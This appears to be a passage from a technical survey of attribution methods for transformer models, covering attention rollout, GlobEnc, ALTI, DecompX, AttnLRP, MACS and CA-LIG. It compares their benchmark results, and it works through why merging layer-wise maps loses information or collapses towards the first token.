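Each class gets its own map because the gradient differs between classes, although the attention weights are the same. In this layer, attention to "film" counts against "negative" more strongly than attention to "dull" counts for it, but the map for "negative" doesn't show this. A reader would have to compute the map for "positive" as well. Evidence from different heads also can't cancel. If one head contributes 0.5 for a word and another contributes −0.5, the net effect is zero, but the rule gives 0.25.

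The merged scores don't add up to the output, so they are useful only as a ranking. The gradient at layer 1 already includes the effect of every layer above it, and multiplying by layer 2's matrix counts layer 2 again.

Chefer and colleagues tested their 2020 method with the vision Transformer ViT-base on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They removed pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve as a percentage.

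| Map | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM at the last attention layer | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Attention weights of the last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| 2020 method, one layer near the input | 27.33 | 37.42 |
| 2020 method, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| 2020 method, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 |

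Merging all layers improves on the last layer by only 1.0 and 1.7 points. Chefer and colleagues credit most of the method's advantage to combining relevance with gradients. Before the multiplication, each matrix $\bar A_l$ is a class-specific map of one layer, so a researcher who saves these matrices can inspect the layers separately. Later variants for vision models leave some layers out of the product.

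### Better measurements of each layer

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights with the lengths of the vectors into which Kobayashi and colleagues split an attention block's output. It includes the actual residual connection and both normalisations of a BERT layer, but mostly ignores the feed-forward network.

Modarressi and colleagues compared the merged maps with gradient × input scores on SST-2 and added the components one at a time:

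| Entries of each layer's table | Rank correlation on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, half-and-half residual | −0.24 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 |
| Vector lengths, half-and-half residual | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

Replacing the half-and-half allowance raised the correlation considerably for both kinds of entry. The drop to −0.21 shows how fragile the product can be, since describing the layer more completely made the map much worse until the second normalisation was included too. The reference is also weak, because Ali and colleagues had shown that normalisation and attention distort gradient × input.

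ALTI, from Ferrando and colleagues, starts from the same vectors but measures them differently. Let $y_i$ be the block's output at position $i$ and $T_{ij}$ the vector that position $j$ contributes to it. The entry for $j$ is

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_{ij}\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_{ik}\rVert_1\big)}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A vector gets a large share if it lies close to the output. For example, if (6, 0) and (−2, 0) add up to (4, 0), their lengths would give the second vector 25 per cent of the credit. ALTI gives it nothing, because it points away from the result. Opposition within a layer therefore disappears from ALTI's table, much as negative products do in Chefer and colleagues' method.

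Ferrando and colleagues chose absolute values because a few entries of BERT's hidden states are extremely large and dominate once squared. In their SST-2 test, removing the words each method chose lowered the predicted probability by 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for the best gradient method, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for rollout. Although GlobEnc agrees well with gradient scores, it did worse than the best gradient method at finding important words in this test.

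Both methods produce a table for every layer, and the partial products show which words each hidden state contains at that depth. None of these tables depends on the class.

### DecompX carries whole vectors through the model

Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI all reduce the link between two positions to one number per layer. Suppose the hidden state at "film" is the sum of (1, 0) from "dull" and (0, 1) from "film". Each word contributes half when measured by length. If the next layer uses only the second entry, its input comes entirely from "film", but rollout would still assign half to "dull".

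Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this loss by keeping the vectors. They split the hidden state at position $i$ of layer $l$ into one part for each input word $k$:

$$h_i^l=\sum_k h_{i\leftarrow k}^l$$

At the embeddings, each position consists only of its own word. The parts then pass through every component of the model:

1. Attention forms the same weighted sums of the parts as of the whole hidden states, with the attention weights held constant.
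2. The residual connection adds the earlier parts to the new ones, word by word.
3. Normalisation divides all parts at a position by the same number, the standard deviation of the whole vector.
4. In the feed-forward network, DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line from zero to the point where the model actually is. If "dull" contributes 3 and "film" −1 to a ReLU, the total is 2 and the line has slope 1, so the parts stay 3 and −1. If the total is negative, the slope is zero and both parts vanish.
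5. Constant terms, called biases, belong to no word. DecompX divides them among the parts, giving more to parts that are long and closely aligned with the bias.
6. The parts at the CLS position pass through the classification network in the same way.

Each word gets a positive or negative score for every class, and a class's scores add up exactly to its logit. The exact sum doesn't guarantee that the logit is divided correctly among the words, because the division depends on the fixed attention weights, the straight-line approximations and the rule for biases.

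Modarressi and colleagues tested the method with BERT-base on film reviews (SST-2), pairs of sentences where one may imply the other (MNLI), questions with possible answers (QNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). They masked the tokens it ranked most important and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability, averaged over different numbers of masked tokens. A larger drop means the method was better at finding the tokens that mattered to the prediction.

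| | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX is clearly the best on all four datasets. ALTI beats IG on two of them and loses on the other two, though it compared better with IG in Ferrando and colleagues' own tests. In a separate test on SST-2, the classifier saw only the tenth of the tokens that DecompX ranked highest, and its accuracy fell by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89 per cent. Accuracy fell by 7.34 points with the next best method of this kind and by 15.6 with the best gradient method.

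DecompX leads partly because its scores are signed. The gradient methods in this comparison used the length of a vector as the score, so words that oppose the class can rank near the top. Masking those words raises the probability of the class and worsens the method's result. Modarressi and colleagues found that leaving out the classification network hurt DecompX more than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the biases, but that change also replaces the signed class scores with lengths. A reduced version without the classification network, the feed-forward networks or the biases still beat GlobEnc, which is cleaner evidence for keeping vectors.

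Of these methods, DecompX keeps the most information about individual layers. At each layer, it stores a vector for every pair of a word and a position, which shows how much and what kind of information from "dull" has reached "film". However, its usual output is only the list of word scores.

### AttnLRP passes relevance back

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) works backward from the logit, dividing it among the hidden states of the last layer, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the embeddings. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) explains AttnLRP's rules component by component.

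In linear layers, relevance follows each input's contribution, and it passes through the activation function unchanged. For normalisation, AttnLRP holds the standard deviation constant, as Ali and colleagues do. The difference is in attention. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, so all relevance goes to the value vectors. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally:

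$$z=a\,v\quad\Rightarrow\quad R_a=R_v=\tfrac12R_z$$

If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the result has relevance 2, the weight and the value each get 1. The weight's share then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a word can get credit for directing attention to other words as well as for supplying information. For the softmax, AttnLRP uses gradient × input, which doesn't conserve relevance exactly.

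Arras and colleagues show that a small change to the model's code gives the same scores in one backward pass. They replace the product with

$$\hat z=\tfrac12\,a\,v+\big[\tfrac12\,a\,v\big]_{\text{constant}}$$

The value of $\hat z$ is still $av$, but only half of it has a gradient. After similar changes to the nonlinear steps that don't use softmax, ordinary gradient × activation gives AttnLRP relevance at the input and every hidden layer. These changes made the calculation nearly twice as fast as the original software on BERT-base and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

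Computing an AttnLRP map therefore also produces a map for every layer, even if the figure shows only the input scores. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already used intermediate relevance, stopping LRP at a chosen encoder layer to find which attention heads mattered.

Arras and colleagues tested the input scores on 29,000 sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. They explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. ALTI-Logit, one of the methods they compared, extends ALTI from hidden states to a chosen logit. It also lists the contribution of each layer's feed-forward network separately instead of tracing that contribution back to words.

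| Subject in the top two | BERT-base | GPT2-small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Gradient size | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |

AttnLRP is by far the best on Llama but ranks behind ALTI-Logit and the older LRP on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the model family matters so much. The test also assumes that a model uses the subject to choose the right verb form, although other words, such as "these", can also indicate it.

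The evaluation did not test the hidden-layer scores, because the correct token is easy to define only at the input. The good results therefore support AttnLRP's merged map, but they don't show that its map of layer 9 is accurate.

### MACS looks for consistent attention

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, designed the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS) for text generators. They argue that rollout adds up so many weak routes that the important ones become hard to see. MACS looks only at direct attention from the position that predicts the next token to each input token. It has four steps:

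1. Add up the attention that goes to previously generated tokens and divide it equally among the input tokens.
2. At each layer, take the highest attention weight $m'_{l,i}$ that any head gives to input token $i$.
3. Raise low values with $m_{l,i}=\alpha m'_{l,i}+(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha=0.8$. No factor can then fall below 0.2, so a single layer can't erase a token.
4. Multiply the factors of all layers to get $C_i=\prod_l m_{l,i}$, and express each score as its distance from the average in standard deviations.

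Suppose one token has maximum weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in three layers, and another has 0.9, 0.05 and 0.55. Both average 0.5, but MACS gives the first a score of 0.6³ = 0.216 and the second 0.92 × 0.24 × 0.64 = 0.141, because steadier attention across layers produces a higher score.

Unlike rollout, MACS doesn't follow information from one position to another. A word whose information moved to a neighbouring position in an early layer can get a low score even if the answer depends on it. The factors $m_{l,i}$ form a map for each layer, but their product doesn't show which layer lowered a score.

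Lan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 350 questions about short texts that contain the answer, and measured how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens, on a scale where 1 is perfect. MACS scored 0.601, AttnLRP 0.565, rollout 0.147 and a random ranking 0.113. The margin between MACS and AttnLRP is small, given the 95 per cent confidence intervals of ±0.03 on both scores. The scores are optimistic because the test used the generation step whose map best fitted the known answer. When Lan and colleagues blocked attention to the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tokens, MACS and AttnLRP did about equally well, and both did much better than rollout.

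The practical advantage of MACS is its cost, which Lan and colleagues measured while the model wrote summaries.

| | Peak memory (MB) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16,088 | 7.46 |
| MACS | 17,998 | 5.69 |
| AttnLRP | 24,112 | 3.49 |
| Rollout | 42,649 | 3.04 |

The figures for rollout cover only the texts it could process before memory ran out. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in generators, masking later tokens biases rollout's scores towards the start of the text, and they recommended correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

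### Which methods are still in use

Rollout is now mainly a weak baseline, as in Lan and colleagues' comparison. Arras and colleagues left out rollout and ALTI because earlier tests had found them worse than methods that decompose a logit, and because their maps aren't tied to a particular prediction. They also excluded Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method, which they said was numerically unstable and had to restore conservation artificially. GlobEnc matters mostly as a step towards DecompX.

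Researchers currently use AttnLRP both as a baseline and as a tool for studying models. Allouche and Keshet (2026) used its rules to measure how much multimodal models rely on each kind of input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) used the modified gradient to find which past values influence a forecast.

Older merged maps can still help to check a single layer. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained sentiment classifiers to make their explanations match the words that people had marked as important. When the training target was attention in the last layer, that layer's agreement with the marked words rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a 100-point scale. Agreement changed much less in the merged maps, from 58.5 to 58.4 for DecompX and from 59.0 to 64.5 for ALTI. Training had changed the last layer's attention, but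 the classifiers still used much the same words as before.

Rollout was harder to manipulate. Adding it to the ordinary training goal barely raised its agreement, from 27.9 to 28.7. When Ferreira and colleagues forced a close match, rollout reached 89.1, and this time the ALTI and DecompX maps changed too, scoring 87.9 and 76.9. Forcing the match also lowered the classifiers' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 92.95 to 90.78 on SST-2.

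## What does a merged map lose?

A merged map gives each word one score for the whole model, so even an accurate one can't show which layer combined the word with others or used it for the decision. In text generators with many layers, attention rollout can also put almost all of the score on the first token, whatever the text.

### Different layers, same map

Take a model with two layers and a text of two tokens. One layer mixes the tokens according to the table

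$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

In the mixing layer, whose table is $M$, the first position's output is 80 per cent its own content and 20 per cent the second's, while the second position's output is 70 per cent its own content and 30 per cent the first's. The other layer changes neither position, so its table is the identity matrix $I$. Since $MI=IM=M$, the merged map is $M$ whether the mixing happens in layer 1 or layer 2.

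Both cases are possible under rollout's rule, which averages a layer's attention weights with the identity matrix. A layer gets the table $M$ if both positions put 0.6 of their attention on the first token and 0.4 on the second. It gets the table $I$ if each position attends only to itself. The layers can also share the work. Two layers that both have the table

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.883&0.117\\0.176&0.824\end{pmatrix}$$

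give $S\,S=M$, apart from rounding.

Skipping layer 1 would distinguish these models. It would remove all the mixing if layer 1 did it, none if layer 2 did it, and roughly half if both layers have the table $S$. The merged map is the same in all three cases, even though every table in the example is exact, so measuring the individual layers more accurately can't solve the problem.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, write out what the product contains. With $A_l$ for the attention weights of layer $l$, and leaving out the factor of one half, rollout is

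$$(A_L+I)\cdots(A_1+I)=I+\sum_l A_l+\sum_{l<m}A_mA_l+\dots+A_L\cdots A_1$$

Each term collects the routes with the same number of attention steps. Information can either pass through attention or skip it at each layer, so a 12-layer model has $2^{12}=4{,}096$ possible routes. One route has no attention step, 12 have one, and 924 have six. The one-step term is a sum over the layers, so reordering them would not change it. The longer products depend on the order of the layers, but the final map adds them together, and nobody can separate them from the map alone.

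### Support and opposition can cancel

Some methods score each token's contribution in each layer and then add the scores. Suppose a classifier reads "not dull". In layer 3, "dull" contributes 0.6 to the score for "negative". In layer 9, the model has combined the two words, and "dull" now contributes −0.6 as part of the phrase. The total for "dull" is zero, the same as for a comma that has no effect in any layer.

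Zero may well be the correct total, but it hides that the model used the word twice. Adding up absolute values gives 1.2, which shows that the word was active but not in which direction. Rollout's tables contain no negative numbers, so it can't have this kind of cancellation or show opposition.

Ordinary gradients have the same difficulty even before anyone merges layers, because a gradient already sums the effects of all routes to the output. *AtP* (2024) examines this for attribution patching, which estimates how the output would change if one part of a model took the value it has on another prompt. The estimate is the gradient times the difference between the two values. A neuron's effect, for instance, is the sum of its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers.

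If a neuron's direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, its true total effect is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent turns −9 into −9.9, which lowers the estimated total to 0.1 and makes the neuron look a tenth as important as it is.

The paper's remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through whatever one layer adds, recomputes all the estimates, and repeats this for every layer. It then averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the −9 would leave the 10 visible. GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer.

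GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the most important neurons that the ordinary estimate had missed in the language model Pythia-12B. For two of the three neurons that improved most, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which means later layers cancelled most of it. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its estimate must have been too low for another reason, perhaps because indirect routes cancelled one another.

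### How a product can lose the input

Multiplication can also remove a word from the map. In a text generator, the first token can attend only to itself. Suppose there is one more token, which divides its attention evenly between the two. With rollout's half-and-half allowance for the residual connection, each layer has the table

$$\hat A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat A^{L}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1-0.75^{L}&0.75^{L}\end{pmatrix}$$

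The second token keeps three quarters of its weight in each layer and passes the rest to the first token. None of that weight returns, because the mask prevents the first token from attending to later ones. The second token has about 3 per cent of the weight at its own position after 12 layers, and 0.01 per cent after 32.

These figures depend heavily on how much weight the method gives to attention and how much to the residual connection:

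| Weight on attention | Second token keeps, per layer | After 12 layers | After 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 50% | 0.02% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 (rollout) | 75% | 3.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 54% | 19% |

The loss is faster in longer texts. If the last of 256 tokens spreads its attention evenly over all of them, it keeps just over half its weight in each layer under rollout's rule, and 0.03 per cent after 12 layers. Chowdhury (2026) derives a general formula for even attention in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*. If attention has weight $\alpha$ in each of $H$ layers, the share that reaches the last position through residual connections alone is $(1-\alpha)^H$.

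Attention doesn't have to be even for this to happen. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the product of attention tables in a text generator converges to the first token as the number of layers grows. Let $P_{ij}^{(t)}$ be the share of token $j$ in the hidden state at position $i$, with $t$ counting the layers. Then $P_{i1}^{(t)}$ tends to 1 for every position, and all later tokens vanish at least exponentially fast:

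$$P_{ij}^{(t)}\le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon\big)^{t}\qquad\text{for } 1<j\le i$$

The constants $C$ and $\epsilon$ lie between 0 and 1. The theorem applies to a model with one attention head per layer and no residual connections, feed-forward networks or position encoding. It assumes the query and key matrices stay bounded in size and the value matrices don't make the hidden states grow without limit.

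The proof follows the two-token example and doesn't depend on what the words mean. Under these assumptions the match scores are bounded, so the softmax gives every permitted token a weight of at least $\epsilon > 0$. Each position from $j$ onwards can attend to the $j-1$ tokens before $j$, so it passes at least $(j-1)\,\epsilon$ of its weight to them in each layer. The mask prevents that weight from returning to position $j$ or later.

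Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but doesn't stop it. If all tokens can attend to a prefix of several tokens, the weight ends up on the whole prefix instead of on the first token alone.

Even when every layer gives the most weight to the nearest words, this only partly preserves their weight in the merged map. Suppose that attention in each layer falls off with distance $x$ in proportion to $e^{-mx}$. The number of routes from a distant token grows with depth, because information can travel in many different combinations of steps. Wu and colleagues find that the merged weight after $t$ layers is greatest at a distance of roughly $t/(e^m-1)$. With $m=0.8$, the value in their experiments, the peak is about 10 positions back for $t=12$ and 26 for $t=32$. The merged map therefore shifts towards the start of the text as layers are added.

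Liang and colleagues found something similar in rollout maps of Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. In each model, the maps for two different texts looked much the same, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens, such as Llama's start-of-text marker.

They then trained an image classifier to recognise which text a map came from and tested it on maps from a model it had not seen. For Qwen2-1.5B, it recognised 27.9 per cent of the rollout maps but 76.5 per cent of maps made only from routes with three attention steps. For the encoder ELECTRA-base, the figures were 13.6 per cent for rollout and 95.2 per cent for routes with one step. A low score can mean that the maps differ between models as well as that they distinguish texts poorly. Still, the results fit the impression from the pictures, and the ELECTRA result suggests that the causal mask isn't the only cause of rollout's low scores.

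Liang and colleagues blame the routes with many attention steps, and rollout gives these routes most of the weight. In a 12-layer model with the half-and-half rule, routes with four to eight attention steps together get 85 per cent of the weight, while routes with one step get 0.3 per cent.

### Measuring the residual connection

The input doesn't disappear from real models in the way that the theorem predicts for the product. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the influence of each position on the next token and found that recent tokens still had a clear effect in models with up to 80 layers. To explain this, they keep rollout's multiplication but measure the weight of attention in each layer:

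$$R_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_tA_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{\lVert X_t\rVert+\lVert U_t\rVert-\lVert X_{t-1}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X_t\rVert}$$

$X_{t-1}$ holds the hidden states before the attention block, $U_t$ is the update attention adds, and $X_t$ is their sum. The formula averages two measures of how much length attention contributes. The first is the update's own length, $\lVert U_t\rVert$, and the second is the change in the hidden states' length when the update is added, $\lVert X_t\rVert-\lVert X_{t-1}\rVert$. Dividing the average by the final length, $\lVert X_t\rVert$, gives attention's share.

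For example, suppose the hidden states have length 10 and the update has length 3. If the two are at right angles, their sum has length 10.44 and $\lambda_t$ is 0.16. If they point the same way, $\lambda_t$ is 0.23, and if they point in opposite directions, $\lambda_t$ is 0. All three values are far below rollout's 0.5.

With these weights, the result of Wu and colleagues depends on whether the sum of $\lambda_t$ over infinitely many layers is finite. If it is, every token keeps a positive share at its own position. If it is infinite, the first token ends up with the entire share. Any constant weight has an infinite sum, so rollout with a fixed half still collapses, only more slowly than a product without residual connections. Weights that shrink towards zero prevent the collapse only if they shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, as the weights $1/t^2$ do but $1/t$ don't.

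The proof needs three conditions:

- The query and key matrices are bounded, as in the theorem of Wu and colleagues.
- The value matrices may enlarge the hidden states only by a limited total amount, counting each layer in proportion to $\lambda_t$.
- Any bonus or penalty for a token's position stays within a fixed range.

The model in the proof also has no feed-forward networks or normalisation. Real models have a finite number of layers, so their weights have a finite sum, and the theorem doesn't determine whether a particular 32-layer map is usable. The total amount of mixing still matters more than the number of layers in these models. In the two-token example, the second token keeps approximately $e^{-\frac12\sum\lambda_t}$. For 32 layers with a weight of 0.1 each, this gives 20 per cent, close to the exact 19 per cent.

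Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the method on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text, 30 settings in all. For each position in texts of 256 tokens, they measured the length of the gradient of the predicted token's probability and averaged it over the texts. These averages form a profile across positions, which they compared with the profile from each kind of rollout. The distance between two profiles is the average distance the weight must move along the text to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

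| Rollout | Distance to gradient profile (30 settings) | Distance to blank-out profile (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Fixed half | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Measured weights | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A distance of 0.62 corresponds to moving the weight by about 158 positions, and 0.09 to about 23. The measured weights gave the best match in all 30 settings. Because a gradient is an imperfect measure of influence, the second column instead uses a blank-out test, which sets one token's embedding to zero and records the change in the output. The two measures differed by 0.06 on average, so the remaining error of 0.10 isn't much larger than the uncertainty about the correct answer.

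On texts of 2,048 tokens, the advantage depended on the model. The fixed half was almost as good for the 30-layer BLOOM-7B (0.15 against 0.14) but much worse for the 48-layer MPT-30B (0.45 against 0.07).

The formula for the weights also matters. A simpler formula, which divides the length of the update by the sum of the two lengths and ignores their directions, raised the average distance on one text collection from 0.10 to 0.24. However, it did better in three of the five models that use ALiBi, a fixed penalty on attention between distant tokens.

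Herasimchyk and colleagues also predicted whether early and recent tokens would gain or lose influence when they multiplied every attention update in six models by 0.8 or 1.2. All 24 predictions had the right direction, though four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. For BLOOM-7B with weaker attention, they predicted that the last 26 positions would gain 8.4 percentage points of influence, but the measured gain was only 2.3.

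All these tests concern averages over many texts, so a map that showed the same curve for every text could pass them. For the five ALiBi models, the attention tables contained only the mask and the distance penalty, with no information about the words. The results show that a product over all layers can give the right amount of weight to the beginning, middle and end of a text, but the experiment doesn't test whether it picks out the right word in a particular sentence.

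### When a total is the right answer

Many people who use saliency maps aren't interested in layers. An editor who wants to know whether a news classifier relied on the agency's name needs one score for that name, and 13 maps would make the answer harder to find. But even a perfect total is useless to someone who wants to know which layer to modify.

A merged map can also recover information that attention in the later layers no longer shows. In the six-layer encoder that Abnar and Zuidema tested, the rollout map matched the effect of replacing a word more closely as it included more layers, while attention in layers 2 to 5 barely matched it. That model was shallow and had no causal mask, so the product was unlikely to collapse.

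Rollout's failures in deeper models are weak evidence about merging in general. If another method that also gives one score per word avoids a fault, that fault comes from rollout's formula. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) made a useful comparison on Llama 3.1 8B in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They measured the probability of the correct next token when the model saw only the highest-ranked tokens, then subtracted its probability when those tokens were missing. A larger difference means a better map.

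| Map | Completing facts | Questions about a text | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Rollout did worse than a random order at completing facts. Averaging the attention from the last token did better than rollout on all three tasks, although an average contains even less information about the order of the layers than a product does. The difference must therefore come from how rollout combines the layers, since both methods combine them. The best method in the table, which Jantsch and colleagues designed, also produces a single score per token. It starts from the output direction for the correct token and passes it back through all the layers.

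*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* gives similar evidence from a very different field. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied models that read a cell as a list of genes and predict the cell's type. They ranked the genes by score, removed them once from most to least relevant and once from least to most, and combined the two results into one number. In two text generators adapted to this task, rollout scored 0.017 and −0.002, about the same as a random order (0.013 and 0.005). AttnLRP, which also gives one score per gene, scored 1.283 and 0.945.

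In scGPT, an encoder, rollout scored 0.885, clearly better than the random order but far below AttnLRP's 5.140. Rollout failed completely only in the two models with a causal mask, as one would expect if the weight had collapsed towards the start of the list. Three models are too few to be sure that the mask is responsible, since they also differ in size and training.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) object in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* that attention-based methods such as rollout show how information moves inside the model but don't measure how much a token influences the prediction. AttnLRP and DecompX avoid this problem because they compute scores for a chosen output.

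Such scores can be accurate enough to act on. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used AttnLRP to study 60 cases in which a language model made a mistake. Masking the highest-ranked tokens, an average of only 1.7 per case, changed the wrong prediction every time. An older version of LRP did about as well. High-scoring tokens included parts of instructions the model had to follow, such as "not allowed" and "commas". A developer can use the map to see which words to look at, but would still have to examine the layers to find out where the model went wrong in using them.

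## Does computing Integrated Gradients at every layer fix the loss?

Integrated Gradients (IG) at every layer can recover the detail that a merged map loses, as long as the maps of the layers stay separate. Take again the two tokens and two layers whose merged map is $M$. The first position ends up with 80 per cent of its own content and 20 per cent of the second token's, and the second position with 70 per cent of its own and 30 per cent of the first's. Suppose each token carries a value of 1 and the model reads its output, also 1, from the first position. The merged map gives the tokens 0.8 and 0.2 whichever layer did the mixing. IG on the hidden states between the two layers, with a baseline of zero, gives a different map in each case:

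| Layer that mixes the tokens | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both equally | 0.883 | 0.117 |

In the last row, the first position keeps 88.3 per cent of its own content in each layer. After two such layers, the share is 0.883² + 0.117 × 0.176 = 0.80. The second term is the first token's content that returns through the second position, which takes 17.6 per cent from the first in each layer.

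Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (CA-LIG) builds on this idea. It computes IG at every layer of a classifier, but then multiplies the results into one map. Mersha and Kalita proposed the method in a February 2026 preprint, which has a counterpart in the journal *Neurocomputing*.

They argue that existing methods either merge relevance across the whole network, losing what is specific to each layer, or miss how a word's role shifts as the model adds context. They also see a "final-layer bias" in most methods, including IG. That description of IG is misleading, because IG normally scores the input embeddings using gradients that pass through every layer. However, standard IG doesn't keep a record of the layers in between. AttnLRP and the method of Chefer and colleagues do, although most users keep only the merged map.

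### How CA-LIG builds its map

For each layer $l$, CA-LIG runs IG on the hidden states, with 50 points along the integration path. Position $t$ gets a score $R_t^l$, which is positive if the position supports the chosen class and negative if it opposes it. CA-LIG also takes the gradient of the class score $y$ with respect to every attention weight, $\nabla A_l=\partial y/\partial A_l$. This gradient measures how much $y$ would change if one position attended slightly more to another.

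The method then multiplies the two signals, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix for the residual connection. With $N(R^l)$ for the normalised scores, the table for one layer and the final map are

$$\bar A_l=\mathbb E_h\big[\lambda\,\big(\nabla A_l\odot N(R^l)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,N(R^l)\big]+I,\qquad C=\bar A_1\,\bar A_2\cdots\bar A_L$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Mersha and Kalita normalise each row before multiplying the tables. Each entry of $C$ represents one token's influence on another position, and they read positive entries as support for the class and negative entries as opposition to it.

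Suppose "dull" has a normalised score of 0.6 for "negative", and the attention from CLS to "dull" has a gradient of 2. With $\lambda=1$, the entry is 1.2. Unlike rollout, the formula doesn't use the attention weight itself, so a connection with almost no attention can get a large entry if increasing that attention would strongly affect the output.

Mersha and Kalita use $\lambda=1$ in all the experiments and describe it as a balanced fusion of the two signals. At this value the second term disappears. Both signals still enter through their product, but $\lambda$ no longer balances them. Mersha and Kalita list the manual choice of $\lambda$ as a limitation.

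The February version is unclear about some details that affect the result. It names two ways to normalise the scores, symmetric min-max and L1. L1 divides by the sum of the absolute values, so scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the min-max version stretches the scores to fill the range from −1 to 1, the same scores become 1, −0.33 and −1, so weak support appears as opposition. The paper also specifies a baseline of zero embeddings, but at layer 8 this could mean either hidden states of zero or the hidden states that zero embeddings produce there. These two baselines can give different totals.

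Mersha and Kalita's formula may also multiply the layers in the wrong order. It has the same form as the formula of Chefer and colleagues, who number the layers from the output down, so their product starts at the output. Mersha and Kalita write the product in the same order but number the layers from the embeddings up, so their formula, taken literally, would trace the layers backwards. Their code would show which order they used, and they promised to release it once a journal accepted the paper.

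### Support, opposition and the final product

CA-LIG's formula can get the sign wrong within a single layer, even though separating support from opposition is one of the method's main selling points. Suppose someone explains the class "positive" for the review "dull film". The position of "dull" opposes that class, with a normalised score of −0.6. More attention from CLS to "dull" would also lower the class score, so the gradient is negative too, say −2. Both values are evidence against the class, but their product is +1.2, so the entry marks "dull" as support. Setting $\lambda=1$ removes the term that would have kept the minus sign.

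The same can happen between layers. If the entry from CLS to the position of "film" is −0.5 in layer 2, and the entry from "film" to "dull" is −0.4 in layer 1, the route through both adds 0.2 to the score of "dull".

Multiplying signs would be correct if each table described how a layer's output responds to its input, because two reversals cancel out. Suzuki and colleagues compute local shares of this kind inside BERT. They chain the shares for attention and the feed-forward network, and the result still adds up to one for every outgoing position. But those shares aren't tied to a class. CA-LIG's entries all refer to the final class score, so two successive negative entries both count against the class, and multiplying them wrongly gives a positive value.

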